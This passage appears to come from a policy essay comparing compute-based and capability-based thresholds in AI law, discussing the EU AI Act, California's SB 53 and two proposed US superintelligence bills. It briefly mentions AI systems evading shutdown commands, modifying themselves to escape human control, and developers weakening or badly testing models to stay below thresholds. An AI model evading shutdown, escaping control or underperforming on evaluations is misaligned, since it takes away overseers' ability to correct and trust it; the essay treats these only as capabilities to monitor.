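A threshold based on capability ratings would also be hard to apply when developers update their models. The Commission generally treats all of a developer's versions from the same large pre-training run as one model. If an update raised the rating from 3.8 to 4.2, the law would have to specify whether the duty applied only to the new version or also to the older ones. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A smaller modification could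 also take a model across a capability threshold, and the law would have to specify which company was then responsible.

### Ratings that are out of date

A law could rely on published ratings instead of requiring tests of each model. Suppose legislators had decided in 2025 that certain duties would begin once the OECD rated AI at level 3 for problem solving. By December 2026, those duties would not have begun, however much AI had improved, because the OECD had not updated its 2024 rating of level 2.

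A fixed threshold for individual models would go out of date as models improve. Only o1 scored above 4.5 in the study by Burden and colleagues, but a threshold meant for a few exceptional models will eventually apply to most new ones.

This is a fault only if the law is meant for the few most advanced models. If level 4.5 marked the point at which a model became dangerous, the duty should apply to every model that reached it. Unless legislators explain why they chose a level, nobody reviewing the law can tell whether to raise the threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold as technology changes, but Article 51 still has the original figure of 10^25.

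### When the legal test is human ability

Some proposed laws do refer to human ability. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US bill, which has not become law, to ban artificial superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

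"Superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people, but the first part of this definition requires only that AI match them. The summary also doesn't specify which people, or how many domains make a "broad range". Depending on those details, the definition might already cover the leading systems of late 2026, or it might not cover any system for years.

Current AI systems probably meet the standard of an average adult working on written tasks, since they do well even on olympiad mathematics and doctoral-level science. It is less clear whether they meet the standard of a specialist in each field, because workers rejected many of the AI responses in Lyu and Thompson's data. They fall short of level 5 on the OECD's scales, which requires AI to reproduce every aspect of human ability.

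Supporters of the bill could reply that the low bar is intentional, because a ban that waits until AI has clearly surpassed people may come too late. This is a serious argument for acting early, but accepting it means banning some systems that companies already sell. Legislators who accept it should openly say that they intend to ban those systems, instead of leaving prosecutors and courts to settle what "human" means.

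The severe penalties also make false alarms worse relative to missed models. A legislator might accept many false alarms if each led only to an extra safety report, but not if an innocent engineer could go to prison. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed model, the best cut-off in the earlier example moves from 3.81 to about 4.19.

Another part of the bill's summary suggests a more workable approach, in which a new federal agency would monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Testing for these is difficult too, but an evaluator can at least give a system a shutdown command or a simulated network and observe what it does, without first deciding which people to compare it with.

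Another US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, uses similar words in a narrower definition. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most domains, operates autonomously for long periods and might be able to modify itself to escape human control. The government would test for such systems and report on them. A vague definition does less harm in this bill than in a criminal ban, because evaluators can describe a borderline system without deciding whether it is legal.

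### Compute and capability compared

Compute thresholds look less reliable now than when legislators chose them. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. If Anthropic counts operations as California does, those models fall below the threshold for "frontier models" in the state's Senate Bill 53. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had started training even one model above that threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it may cover many of the models that California's does not.

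Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models. Lowering the threshold would cover those models, but also weaker ones whose developers used the same amount of computation less efficiently.

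Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. This matters for California's criterion that outsiders should be able to verify whether the law covers a model. A developer can easily count operations from its own records, but outsiders may have to guess.

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer know the result before training? | Usually | Only as a forecast |
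| Is the result easy to determine? | Fairly, from the developer's records | No, it depends on tasks, prompts and tools |
| Can outsiders check it? | Rarely without those records | Yes, if they can test the model |
| What happens when training methods improve? | More capable models escape | More models reach the threshold |
| How can a developer stay below it? | Use less computation or distil a larger model | Weaken the model or test it badly |

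Compute thresholds and test-based thresholds fail in different ways, so a law can use one to compensate for the other's weaknesses. It can use compute to identify, before training begins, which developers must prepare for testing and basic safety duties. It can then use test results to decide whether a model needs stricter safeguards, and keep the basic duties in place while a borderline result is disputed. The AI Act already has much of this structure. It sets a presumption based on compute, lets developers contest it, and allows regulators to designate models that fall below the compute threshold.

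But the power to designate a model is useful only if the Commission knows what the model can do. If a small distilled model falls below the 10^25 threshold, its developer may not have to submit any evaluation of its capabilities. The EU could close this gap by requiring a short set of standard tests for every general-purpose model, including those below the threshold, and by retesting a random sample itself. This would add a little paperwork for developers of weak models, but it would give the Commission a reason to look more closely at a 14-billion-parameter model that outscored GPT-4o.
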